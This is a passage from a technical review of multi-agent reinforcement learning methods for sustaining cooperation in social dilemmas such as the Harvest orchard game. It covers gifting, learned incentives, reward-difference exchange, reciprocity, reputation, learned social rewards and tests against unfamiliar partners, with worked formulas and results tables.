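The researchers used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Leaving reputation aside, cooperating instead of defecting changes $U_i$ by $-c$, whatever the partner does, and changes $S_i$ by $b-c$. The total change is

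$$-(1-w)c + w(b-c) = wb - c,$$

so cooperation pays if $w$ is above $c/b$. With a benefit five times the cost, as in the experiments, the threshold is 0.2.

In groups of ten agents that could see one another's reputations, introspection raised cooperation to as much as 75%, while ordinary learners mostly defected. Too much introspection was counterproductive because the imagined payoffs outweighed the real ones. The agents also sometimes disagreed about which reputation label meant "good", and introspection could not resolve this.

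Anastassacos and colleagues did not test a resource that can run out. In principle, the idea suits Harvest well, since an agent that strips patches would find that a group of its copies soon had nothing to eat. But the agent would have to simulate a whole episode of Harvest to find this out, which requires a model of how apples regrow, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it can look up its payoff against a copy in a table.

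### Suggesting what others should do

Agents can also suggest to one another how to act. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024), each agent learns its own policy and suggestions for its neighbours' policies. It chooses the suggestions that would most improve its own return while staying close to what the neighbours actually do. In Harvest, an agent might suggest that a neighbour leave a patch alone.

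Each agent then improves its own return, subject to a penalty for departing from the suggestions it receives. If a neighbour suggests eating with probability 0.2 and the agent eats with probability 0.9, the penalty is proportional to $(0.9-0.2)^2 + (0.1-0.8)^2 = 0.98$. If the agent lowers its probability to 0.6, the sum falls to 0.32. The researchers prove that this kind of training maximises a lower bound on the group's total return, under limits on how far policies and suggestions can differ.

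The suggestions convey harm only roughly, though they don't reveal anyone's rewards. The strength of the penalty depends on the receiving agent's own advantages, so a neighbour's loss matters only through how extreme its suggestion is. Agents must also send one another their policies' action probabilities in the situations they have met, which reveals their behaviour in detail. Only the penalty makes an agent follow the suggestions, so an owner could remove it and leave all the restraint to the other agents.

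Jin and colleagues report that their method is competitive with methods that share policies or value estimates, or that use designed social rewards. Episodes in their version of Harvest last only 100 steps. At the regrowth rates in Hughes and colleagues' version, a cell with one apple nearby would take 200 steps on average to refill, so much of the damage from overharvesting would come after the episode ended.

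## Incentives, sanctions and reputation among agents

A selfish agent has no reason to follow a neighbour's suggestion that it leave a patch alone, but it may learn restraint if the neighbour can reward it for holding back or penalize it for overharvesting. No planner provides these incentives, so the agents themselves need a reason to provide them.

### What one neighbour would pay

In the orchard with seven agents, eating an apple whose removal prevents three future apples gives the taker a net gain of 0.57. A neighbour could persuade it to leave the apple by transferring slightly more reward than that, but the neighbour would lose overall because its own share of the three apples is only 0.43. If all six neighbours split the transfer, each would give about 0.1 and gain 0.43, but each would do better still if the other five provided all of it.

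More generally, if eating an apple costs a group of $n$ agents $c$ future apples, the taker needs at least $1 - c/n$ to leave it, and one neighbour gains $c/n$. Paying alone is worthwhile only if $c$ is above $n/2$. For seven agents:

| Future apples lost | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment the taker needs | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| One neighbour's gain | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

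Paying other agents not to eat the less valuable apples is therefore a social dilemma of its own. The payment must also depend on the apple staying on the tree, and it is wasted if a third agent eats the apple.

### Gifts that disappear

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let ten agents in Harvest give rewards to one another. Each agent had a gifting beam as well as the time-out beam, and learned by deep Q-learning when to use them. The beam split a gift of 1 equally among all the agents in its range. The researchers compared three rules:

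- Zero-sum: the giver loses 1 for every gift.
- Fixed budget: each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- Replenishable budget: an agent earns one free gift for every two apples it eats.

Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of budget went through a collapse between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. Zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and reached their final performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

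Rewards for restraint were probably not the main reason. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, including gifts, and a zero-sum agent loses 1 unit of reward when it gives a gift with anyone in range. Lupu and Precup think these agents learned to remove others with the time-out beam to avoid that loss, so they could already aim it by the time apples ran short. For most of the collapse period, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but hit their targets more reliably. All the groups ended up with the same number of agents in play.

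When the researchers switched off both beams, agents from late in training stripped the map of apples under every rule. Zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they sometimes left isolated apples alone. Gifts may therefore have encouraged some temporary restraint.

Gifting fell almost to zero. A giver gives up reward immediately, while any benefit depends on what the recipient does later, and an agent that gives nothing still receives the others' gifts. The agents also could not tell one another apart, so they could not withhold gifts from those that never gave any in return.

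Temporary gifts can help where agents need them only at the start. In the Stag Hunt, for example, learners often settle for foraging. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) found that agents able to give gifts did so early in training, which made hunting less risky, and then learned to hunt together. With the payoffs used earlier (2 for hunting together, −4 for hunting alone and 1 for foraging), a gift of 3 to an agent that hunts alone would lower the required confidence that a partner will hunt from 0.83 to 0.67. Once both agents hunt, neither needs the gift. In Harvest, agents would still need gifts if the temptation to take the last apples remained after everyone had learned to cooperate.

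Agents can also choose who receives their gifts. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent infers a weight for its social relationship with every other agent and gives that agent the corresponding fraction of its reward. An agent with weights of 0.7 for itself, 0.3 for one neighbour and 0 for another would keep 0.7 of the reward from each apple and give the rest to the first neighbour. The group's total reward stays the same. Because the inferred relationship determines the size of the gift, the agent does not have to learn by trial and error that giving benefits it.

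### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to learning which incentives to offer other agents. It adjusts actions based on the rewards that follow in the same episode, but an incentive changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The giver's algorithm therefore does not attribute the benefit to the incentive.

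Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the method in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, makes this connection explicit. Besides its policy, each agent $i$ has an incentive function, a neural network with adjustable numbers $\eta^i$. The network takes the agent's observation and everyone else's actions, and produces a payment for each of the other agents, between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

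1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient $j$ gets its environment reward plus all the payments from others.
2. Each recipient updates its policy from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$, using this total reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

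Leaving out the cost, the giver's gradient in the last step is

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i,$$

where $J^i$ is the giver's expected environment return in the new episode. The first factor measures how a change in the payments alters the recipient's updated policy. The second measures how that alteration affects the giver. Suppose paying a neighbour one unit more for pulling a lever makes it 5 percentage points likelier to pull after its update, and a certain pull is worth 10 to the giver. The extra unit is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the giver in the next episode, and the benefit can continue in later ones.

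Each giver in LIO pursues only its own return, but its calculation requires knowing how the recipient learns, along with the recipient's policy, observations, actions and rewards. A decentralized version estimates the policy from the recipient's observations and actions, but still needs the rewards.

It also leaves open who funds the payments. They count against the giver only when its incentive function is trained, so its policy never learns from a reduced reward. Gemp and colleagues object that the recipients' extra reward has no source. This does no harm in a simulation, but an owner of real boats would have to fund the payments.

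### What LIO achieved, and a dispute over its test

Over 20 runs of Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. One agent learned to leave through the door and to reward whoever pulled the lever. The decentralized version also solved both games, though more slowly. Selfish agents never found the solution. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action found it in only some runs, which supports the argument that the difficulty lies in connecting rewards with their delayed effects.

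The Cleanup test used two agents on small maps, with five runs per method. Each agent saw the whole map and faced a fixed direction, so it didn't have to learn to turn. It could clean only at the river. One LIO agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it, and their total reward approached that of a centrally trained pair. The researchers also tested how a harvester rewarded three scripted partners. Midway through training, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference.

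In the LIO paper, actor-critic agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Gemp and colleagues ran ordinary actor-critic agents in the same simplified Cleanup and got returns close to the best possible. They concluded that the game does not appear to distinguish between the methods. They did not rerun LIO, because their decentralized software gave agents no access to one another's policies. The comparison agents also differed, since those in the LIO paper had extra actions for giving rewards, which may have made learning harder. The disagreement weakens the evidence from Cleanup but not from Escape Room, where selfish agents failed.

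A self-interested agent may also reward others for behaviour that harms the group. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. With the same payoffs as in Kölle and colleagues' game (−1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim), an incentive of slightly more than 1 is enough to make the partner cooperate with a defector. The two agents' combined environment reward was about −3, better than the −4 from mutual defection but worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

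### Payments that follow the size of the rewards

A payment that outweighs temptation when an apple is worth 1 may fail when it is worth 3. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, therefore propose DRIVE, in which agents calculate payments from differences between their rewards. At each step:

1. An agent checks whether its latest reward and its new prospects are at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends the reward to its neighbours, which in Harvest are the agents in its view.
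2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward so far in the current round of training, and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

If $\bar r^j$ is neighbour $j$'s average and $\Delta^{ij} = \bar r^j - r^i$ is its reply to agent $i$, agent $i$ learns from

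$$u^i = r^i - \min_j \Delta^{ji} + \min_j \Delta^{ij}.$$

A minimum counts as zero if the agent has no replies of that kind. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector earns 0 and its victim averages −3, so the victim replies with −3, which leaves the defector with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperating is now better against a cooperator (−1 instead of −3) and against a defector (0 instead of −2).

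Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation each player's best choice in any two-player prisoner's dilemma. The proof assumes that the victim's average has settled at the payoff for being exploited and that only the defector sends a request. It concerns incentives and does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

Tripling all rewards triples the differences between them, and adding a constant to all rewards leaves the differences unchanged. The researchers prove that neither change affects DRIVE's learning updates if agents normalise their returns in each round of training. By contrast, a rival method called MATE has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In this dilemma a token must be worth at least 1, so it would have to be worth at least 3 if the rewards were tripled. DRIVE's guarantee holds only if every agent's rewards change in the same way. In Demir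 and colleagues' orchard, where half the agents received three times as much reward per apple, DRIVE would treat those agents as exploiters.

The exchange does not measure damage to the stock either. If an agent eats an apple beside a neighbour that averages 0.1 per step, the difference is −0.9, so the eater keeps 0.1 and the neighbour gains 0.9. These amounts are the same whether the apple came from a thick patch or was the last one. With three such neighbours, the eater still loses only 0.9 while each neighbour gains 0.9, so DRIVE can also give out more reward than it takes away. An agent with no one in view keeps the whole reward.

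Even so, DRIVE did well in Harvest with twelve agents and 250-step episodes. With unchanging rewards, MATE achieved the highest sustainability over 20 runs, slightly ahead of DRIVE. The researchers then varied the rewards during training in four ways. A steady increase, a decay towards zero and a stepwise increase hardly affected DRIVE. Its performance dipped when an oscillation repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero, but it recovered quickly. MATE continued to do well only under the steady increase, and LIO also got worse.

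Some of DRIVE's sustainability may come from time-outs. These agents also had the time-out beam, and under three of the four changes, agents with DRIVE spent more time off the map than agents with MATE. The experiment does not separate the effect of time-outs from that of restraint.

### Silence and false replies

DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. In the two-player dilemma, the outcomes when one player defects are:

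| What the players report | Defector's reward | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rules | −3 | 0 |
| The defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
| The victim sends no reply | 0 | −3 |

Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent forgoes the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. But in their own analysis, the silent defector receives the full reward for defecting, so a selfish owner would have a reason to switch off its agent's requests.

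In larger groups, the lowest reply counts, so one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that does send requests. The same rule makes false replies dangerous. If eleven neighbours honestly reply with 0 and a twelfth falsely replies with −10, the agent loses 10. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

### Treating others as they treat the group

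Agents can also respond to a greedy neighbour by becoming greedy themselves, which requires no payments or reports. Tit-for-tat, the classic strategy of this kind, begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's previous move. In Harvest, no single action counts as cooperating, so an agent must first judge how cooperative a series of actions was.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained groups of one "innovator" and four "imitators". The innovator learned only from its environment reward. Each imitator also had a social term,

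$$f = -\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is a score for how considerate an agent has recently been. The imitator loses reward for being either greedier or more considerate than the innovator. If the innovator takes the last apples in a patch, four others soon begin to do the same, so even a selfish innovator has a reason to hold back.

The researchers tried two ways to calculate the score. For Harvest, they wrote a rule that counts the apples within two steps of each apple an agent eats, up to three. The rule then adds up these counts, giving older ones less weight. If each earlier count keeps 0.9 of its value, an innovator that has eaten two apples with three neighbours each scores 5.7, and an imitator that has eaten two apples with one neighbour each scores 1.9. The penalty before rescaling is the squared difference between these scores, $3.8^2 \approx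 14.4$. The rule is a rough guide to restraint, since an agent that eats nothing scores 0, the lowest possible score.

In the second version, the imitator learns the score. It trains a network to predict its own future return from what the innovator observes and does. An action's score is

$$n = Q(o,a) - V(o),$$

the imitator's predicted return after the innovator's action $a$, minus its predicted return before knowing the action. A negative score means the action hurt the imitator. The imitator then runs the same network on its own actions, assuming that they affect the innovator in the same way. It therefore needs behaviour access but not the innovator's rewards, and the method doesn't suit games where agents have different abilities or payoffs.

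In a two-player coin-collecting game, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about 0 to everything else. Because the network's estimates are less reliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, the researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the innovator's policy. In Cleanup, results varied more between runs without this penalty, but copying the policy alone did no better than selfish learning.

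In Harvest, selfish agents ate their apples on average a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for steady eating. Groups with imitators also began to exhaust the apples as they became better at harvesting, but then recovered in both return and sustainability. The recovery was faster and stronger with the hand-written rule than with the learned score, and groups trained with the learned score still came fairly close to depletion. Eccles and colleagues suggest that each agent's effect on the others is easier to detect when apples are scarce. Relying on scarcity to detect these effects leaves little room for error, because a stripped patch cannot recover.

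The innovator's cooperation depended on the imitators. Cleaning and collective return quickly fell when the researchers put copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup and let them keep learning.

### Reputation in people and agents

Imitators watch one leader. Reputation lets every member of a group judge every other, and can make an agent care about that judgement even when nobody retaliates. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents in Clean Up the social term

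$$f^i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c^i,\,0) - \beta\max(c^i - \bar c,\,0).$$

Here $c^i$ is the amount of pollution agent $i$ has cleaned and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The form matches Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for inequality, but it compares contributions instead of rewards. The researchers drew $\alpha$ from 2.4 to 3.0 and $\beta$ from 0.16 to 0.20, so the penalty for a bad reputation was much larger than the penalty for doing extra work. With $\alpha = 2.5$, $\beta = 0.18$ and an average of 10, an agent that has cleaned 6 units loses 10, while one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.72.

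One study compared 120 trained agents with 120 people, playing in groups of five. In one condition, players could tell one another apart and knew who had contributed what. In the other, players looked largely alike and could not reliably track contributions. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned a higher collective return when others could identify them.

This part of the result is close to built in for the agents, because their reward penalises them for cleaning less than average. How groups organised the work is a more informative test. The model predicted that groups with identifiable members would take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and human groups did the same. Groups that took turns more also earned more. The effect on turn-taking was much clearer in the agents than in people, with F statistics (the difference between conditions relative to the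 variation within them) of 758 and 29 respectively. Turn-taking may also follow fairly directly from a reward that encourages equal contributions.

Players in both conditions could give up 4 points to take 40 from another player. The option to fine was therefore not enough to organise the anonymous groups, although knowing who had cleaned may have helped identifiable players choose whom to fine.

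Reputation in this experiment depends on accurate public information about contributions, not on reports that someone could falsify. The anonymous condition shows what happens when that information becomes unreliable, but not when players lie. Harvest would need a different record, because agents show restraint by leaving apples uneaten. Eccles and colleagues' count of neighbouring apples could supply one, but somebody would have to see every apple that an agent eats. Each agent in the *Gossip Agents* version of Harvest has a restricted view, so a complete record would require combining what several agents saw. Even complete information about reputations may not be enough, since Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could see everyone's label and still sometimes disagreed about which one meant "good".

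## Learning the social term from group outcomes

Eccles and colleagues had to write a rule that counts the apples around each apple eaten so that agents in Harvest could judge one another. Such a rule takes insight to design and may be useless in another game. It is often easier to judge which of two groups managed its orchard better than to specify what reward each agent should have received at every step. In some methods, the designer therefore makes only that judgement, and an algorithm finds the individual rewards. LOPT's planner also learns from group welfare, and LIO agents learn which incentives to offer, but the methods here produce a reward function that agents can learn from without incentives from a planner or other agents.

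### Evolving the reward

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), agents learn policies from their environment reward plus a social term, while an evolutionary algorithm changes the social term more slowly. The algorithm copies the versions that led to high returns, with small random changes, and discards those that led to low returns.

The social term comes from a tiny neural network. Its input $\mathbf{e}^i_t$ lists a fading total of every agent's rewards, starting with agent $i$'s own, and its output is

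$$f^i_t = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\max(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{e}^i_t + \mathbf{b},\,0).$$

Evolution sets the numbers in $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. The network has only two hidden units, but these are enough to reproduce the envy and guilt penalties exactly when there are two agents. It can also represent other preferences, such as taking pleasure in others' rewards.

Whether selection favours restraint depends on whose returns the algorithm uses. In a group of five, eating an apple that reduces future growth by three apples gives the taker a net gain of 0.4 and the group a net loss of 2. Suppose a random change to one agent's social term makes that agent spare such apples. Each spared apple counts 0.4 against the change if the algorithm selects by the agent's own return, but 2 in favour of it if all five agents share the social term and the algorithm selects by the group's return.

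Wang and colleagues tested this with a population of 50 agents, which played in groups of five with the fining beam. Some groups were random, and others matched agents with similar records of cooperation. In Harvest, cooperating meant earning less than the group's average.

| Social term | Selected by | Groups | Collective return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | About 400 |
| One per agent | Agent's own return | Random | Moderately higher |
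| None | – | Similar agents | No higher than with random groups |
| One per agent | Agent's own return | Similar agents | Very high |
| One per group | Group's return | Random | About as high as with hand-written inequity aversion |

Agents get a return of roughly 400 by eating every apple as fast as they can. Grouping similar agents raised the return only when they also had a social term. Grouping also requires an honest record of who cooperates, while sharing a social term worked without one.

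The successful version made two changes. The agents shared a social term, and the algorithm selected that term by group return. Selecting a shared term by its users' average return would give the same result, because the average is the group's return divided by five. Sharing may therefore be the essential change.

Evolution also produced different preferences in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights was near zero, and the researchers think agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to oppose overharvesting. This fits the earlier finding that guilt helped in Cleanup and envy helped in Harvest.

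In another version, the social term used the rewards agents expected in future instead of those they had already received. In Harvest, this led to lower returns, more fines and less equality, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict rewards accurately. Both versions need access to other agents' rewards, and the researchers assumed that every agent knew these perfectly.

### Learning from recovery after a shock

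Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, judged groups by how well they coped with a disruption. Two agents shared a tree with 16 apples on an 8 by 8 grid, and both could see the whole grid. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, in which the agents moved at random. At step 500, a disruption removed some of the apples but left at least one.

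They then scored each episode on the apples each agent had eaten, the apples remaining, inequality, and how long agents went between apples. For each indicator $k$, the score compares the disrupted episode with an undisturbed one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + F_k\,\Delta t_f + G_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

Here $t_d$ is the time of the disruption, $\Delta t_f$ is the time from the disruption to the worst point, and $\Delta t_r$ is the recovery time. $F_k$ and $G_k$ are the indicator's average levels in those two periods, as fractions of its undisturbed level. The published definitions use totals over time, but only averages give an undisturbed episode the intended score of 1. If a disruption occurs at step 500 and an indicator averages 60% of normal for the next 100 steps and 80% for the remaining 400, its score is (500 + 60 + 320)/1,000 = 0.88.

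The overall score is the harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57, so a group can't easily make up for an empty tree with good results elsewhere.

The next step turns the ranking into a reward. A function $R(s)$ assigns a reward to each state of the game, and training adjusts it until better episodes have higher totals than worse ones. For an episode $\tau_i$ that ranks above $\tau_j$, one of the two training methods minimises

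$$\max\left(0,\;\delta - \left[\sum_{s\in\tau_i}R(s) - \sum_{s\in\tau_j}R(s)\right]\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin. If the totals are 3.0 and 2.4 and the margin is 1, the error is 0.4, so training pushes the totals further apart. The agents never receive the resilience score, only the reward function.

Some of the learned rewards produced high resilience because the agents hardly ate, so the researchers also considered total harvest when choosing among the variants. They chose a hybrid that adds the learned reward to each agent's own reward for eating. The learned reward uses six hand-designed features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The designer still had to choose these features, but no longer had to set their weights by hand. Rewards that a neural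 network learned from the raw grid did worse, probably because 500 episodes were too few.

The final test used 5,000-step episodes with three disruptions: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and a period in which one agent moved at random. Agents trained with the hybrid reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained with PPO on their own rewards, and they ate more apples in total. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the PPO agents, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, a method that trains a team centrally.

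Restraint is relatively easy for two agents, and even selfish pairs showed it in Willis and colleagues' orchard. The selfish pairs here had only 500 training episodes, so they may have failed partly because they hadn't learned how apples regrow. If so, the learned reward may have helped by supplying that information as well as by changing the agents' interests.

### Predicting rewards from whole episodes

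Caftory and colleagues kept updating the learned reward while the agents trained. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), uses one reward model for all five agents in a version of Harvest with the time-out beam. The model takes an agent's own view and action and predicts a reward $\hat r(o,a)$, which replaces the environment reward entirely. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and a formula scores the group's behaviour.
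2. Each agent updates its policy with PPO, using the predicted rewards.
3. The reward model trains on pairs of stored episodes, learning to predict which one scored higher.

If the predicted rewards in two episodes add up to $s_x$ and $s_y$, the model's probability that the first is better is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}.$$

With totals of 12 and 10, this is 0.88. Pairs with a larger difference in score count for more in training.

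The researchers compared two ways to form the totals. Joint-Episode adds up the predicted rewards of all five agents. Local-Trajectory uses one agent's rewards at a time and labels that agent's behaviour better if its group did better. Under Local-Trajectory, an agent that strips a patch while four others hold back therefore gets the same good label as they do.

With either version of MARP, agents escaped the collapse that had trapped agents using PPO alone. Caftory and colleagues suggest that MARP's store of up to 5,000 episodes may preserve examples of healthy orchards that PPO alone would discard.

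The Joint-Episode model learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with apples on all four sides, although nobody had programmed this distinction. The Local-Trajectory model's rewards did not detectably differ between these cases, or between eating and not eating. Its agents still harvested well, so it is unclear what in their rewards led them to do so.

The researchers combined two goals by multiplying their scores. Multiplying total harvest by sustainability or peace improved the second measure without reducing the harvest. The improvement in peace is particularly informative because the recovery in Perolat and colleagues' experiment depended on agents removing one another. Here the group maintained its harvest with fewer time-outs, so more harvesters stayed on the map.

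Equality steadily declined when Local-Trajectory agents pursued only total harvest, so it needed to be a separate goal. With equality included, both versions first went through a deeper collapse but then maintained high equality.

### High scores without a healthy stock

A reward model can rank every episode correctly without resolving the dilemma. Suppose the score is the total harvest and the model predicts 1 for each apple eaten and 0 otherwise. In Joint-Episode training, the predicted rewards then sum to the total harvest, so the model ranks every pair of episodes correctly. But this is the original environment reward, and each agent still learns only from its own part of the total. The lower reward for isolated apples was therefore fortunate, because the training objective did not guarantee it. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that many different per-step rewards can fit the same judgements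 of whole episodes.

The score may also leave out the final stock. Apples still on the trees when an episode ends add nothing to total harvest, so a group with the highest possible score would pick every remaining apple just before the end. The sustainability measure doesn't count leftover apples either. A designer who wants the orchard to last beyond the episode has to include the final stock in the score.

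Rewarding a healthy stock can cause the opposite problem. If a model rewards agents for having many apples nearby, they can earn reward by standing beside a full tree and eating nothing. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues gave large positive weights to closeness to apples and local density, so each agent's separate reward for eating was important in their hybrid.

### Who judges, and for how many agents

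All three methods relied on formulas for the judgement, not on people. These formulas need information that the agents may not have:

| Method | What the judge needs | What the individual reward needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The group's return | Every agent's recent rewards |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | The full state, each agent's harvest and the time of the disruption | The full state and the agent's own harvest |
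| Caftory and colleagues | For total harvest or equality, every agent's rewards | The agent's own view and action |

MARP requires the least of the agents, because only the judge needs to know the other agents' rewards. Once the model is trained, an agent could use its own copy and keep learning from its own observations. Human judgements could in principle replace the formula, but they would be less consistent, and people might disagree about how much equality matters.

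None of these experiments reused a reward function learned with a small group in a larger one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested four agents on a 16 by 16 grid with three trees, but the original features described exactly two agents, so they first had to learn a new reward from 400 newly recorded and ranked episodes. The table gives averages over 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

| Training | Apples eaten | Steps before the episode ended | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
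|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 |
| Own reward only | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 |
| None (random movement) | 14.5 | 760 | 50 |

The hybrid agents ate more and lasted longer, though their resilience scores were not significantly higher than those of selfish agents. The procedure therefore worked again in a somewhat larger group, but it required repeating most of the work. Comparing episodes also becomes laborious, since 500 episodes form 124,750 pairs.

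MARP's model could be applied to a group of any size because it evaluates one agent's view at a time, but Caftory and colleagues tested only groups of five. A reward learned in a group of five might overvalue restraint in a group of twelve, because in a more crowded orchard a neighbour is more likely to eat an apple that an agent spares.

### When each agent learns its own shaping

If no one can judge the whole group, each agent could try to learn an extra reward from its own experience. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested this with three agents that shared the goal of spreading out over three landmarks without colliding. The task had no resource to deplete. Each agent trained a small network to compute the extra reward from the agent's own observations and actions.

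| Training | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| PPO with a centralised critic | 1.92 | 0.27 |

Learned shaping did no better than independent PPO. Akella blames the changing behaviour of the other learners, the difficulty of working out which agent caused a reward, and a mismatch between individual rewards and the team's goal. A simpler explanation is that the extra network only processes data the agent already has, so it can't supply missing information about the other agents.

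The comparison with centralised training is harder to interpret because the centrally trained team earned far more reward but covered fewer landmarks, even though the task was to cover them. Akella attributes this to better positioning overall, but the two measures are difficult to reconcile. The study also used only one task, one shaping-network design and three random seeds, which is too little to establish a fundamental limit. Its relevance to Harvest is indirect, since selfish agents there also have conflicting interests.

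*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) had more success with agents that each saw only part of a grid and had to find paths through it. The agents shared one shaping function, which learned from rankings of their past behaviour. They needed less experience to learn, including with more agents and with rarer rewards. But when they explored too little, they could fall into repetitive cycles that the shaping function then reinforced.

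This faster learning would not prevent overharvesting, because ARMS ranks behaviour by the rewards that agents already receive. Abboud and Gal prove that, in a game without randomness, an agent's best responses stay the same if the new reward ranks all of the agent's possible histories in the same order as the old one. As with potential-based shaping, selfish agents would still have a reason to strip the orchard, and they may learn to do so sooner.

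## Tests with selfish partners, people and language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far tested agents alongside the partners they had trained with. In a real bay, a boat whose software has learned to limit its catch may fish beside boats that don't limit theirs, and its owner can change the software at any time.

In the orchard with seven agents, an agent loses a net reward of 0.57 by sparing the apple that would lead to three future apples, if everyone else spares it too. If a selfish newcomer eats the apple a moment later, the agent gets nothing and loses the full reward of 1. A social term can outweigh this loss during training, but the agent's owner receives only the environment reward. The owner therefore gains by removing the term, and gains most when another agent would have eaten the spared apple anyway.

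This is the entry problem, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledged a form of it when they noted that selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

### Unfamiliar partners in the orchard

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of games for testing agents with partners they did not encounter in training. Agents can train in a game without limit, but they cannot learn during the test. The score is the average environment reward of the tested agents, excluding their partners.

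Their open version of Harvest has 16 agents. In one test, 14 tested agents face two intruders that harvest unsustainably and often fire the time-out beam. In a harder test, ten tested agents face six intruders. A third test fills the orchard with copies of a single agent to check whether its behaviour works when everyone adopts it. The researchers used three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward.

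| Partners in the test | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Two intruders | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Six intruders | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Copies of one agent | 16.1 | 51.1 | 16.2 | 43.7 | 16.3 | 65.9 |

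Among themselves, prosocial agents earned three to four times as much as selfish ones. Agents that moved at random earned 30, also more than the selfish learners. Two intruders in a group of 16 removed most of the prosocial agents' advantage. With six intruders, the prosocial agents did worse than selfish agents under every algorithm, so an owner of all ten prosocial agents would have done better with selfish ones. The test does not show what an owner would gain by switching a single agent, because it always changes all the tested agents together. Some of the loss may come from time-outs rather than a lack of apples.

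Leibo and colleagues suggest that prosocial agents failed similarly in other games because they had trained only with cooperative partners and so never learned to deal with defectors. In the orchard, a better response would be to harvest sustainably and use the beam on intruders that come too close to a patch.

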